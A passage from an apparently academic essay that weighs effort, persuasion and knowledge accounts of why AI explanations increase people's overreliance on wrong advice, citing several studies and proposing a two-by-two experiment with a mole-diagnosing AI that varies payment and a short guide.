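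A supporter of the effort account could reply that an explanation makes the AI seem more reliable, so checking seems less worthwhile. In the earlier example, if the user's confidence that the AI is right rises from 80% to 90%, the value of a check falls from 10 cents to 5. This reply works, but it relies on persuasion to explain why the user's confidence rose.

Persuasion explains why people given explanations often accept more advice, both right and wrong. This happened in the experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Marusich and colleagues, and among lay people who read LLM reasons in the dermatology study by Xu and colleagues. But if people responded only to fluent writing, contradictions wouldn't have reduced their reliance, and the persuasive versions in the second experiment should have worked better than the neutral ones. The higher rate of corrected errors in the study by Cohen and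 colleagues is also evidence against persuasion being the only cause.

The knowledge account explains why highlights might help only on easy decisions and why sources helped people reject wrong answers. The 2024 version of the MIT Solve study seems to count against it, because Lane and colleagues found similar effects among 72 experts and 156 other screeners. But they counted employees, sponsors and reviewers of MIT Solve as experts, and some of these people may have known little about the health problems the proposals addressed. The comparison is therefore a weak test of whether knowledge protects people from overreliance.

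In the bird study by Morrison and colleagues, even experts sometimes followed photographs that matched the AI's wrong answer. They still kept far more of their correct answers than non-experts did, so knowledge may partly protect people from overreliance.

Lack of knowledge alone also can't account for why an explanation increases overreliance. Someone who doesn't understand an explanation could ignore it and treat the advice as she would without one. She accepts more wrong advice only if she takes the explanation as a reason to trust the advice, perhaps because the explanation sounds competent or matches what she already thinks.

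The accounts therefore explain the results best together. People need enough knowledge to recognise an error and enough reason to look for one. When either is missing, a fluent explanation can make wrong advice more convincing. This combined account fits most of the results, but it could also explain almost any result after the fact, so it needs a direct test.

Such a test could use the AI that diagnoses moles. All participants would be lay people who see its recommendation with normal written reasons, and the researchers would randomly vary two things:

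| | Ordinary payment | High payment for correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No guide | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Short guide to the features of moles | Group 3 | Group 4 |

If people already know enough but are saving effort, high payment should reduce overreliance even without the guide. If they lack knowledge, payment should help only people who have the guide. If neither payment nor the guide makes a difference, persuasion becomes a more plausible cause, although the guide may have been too short. Adding the same four groups without the AI's reasons would show whether the reasons increased overreliance, and whether knowledge or payment changed their effect.
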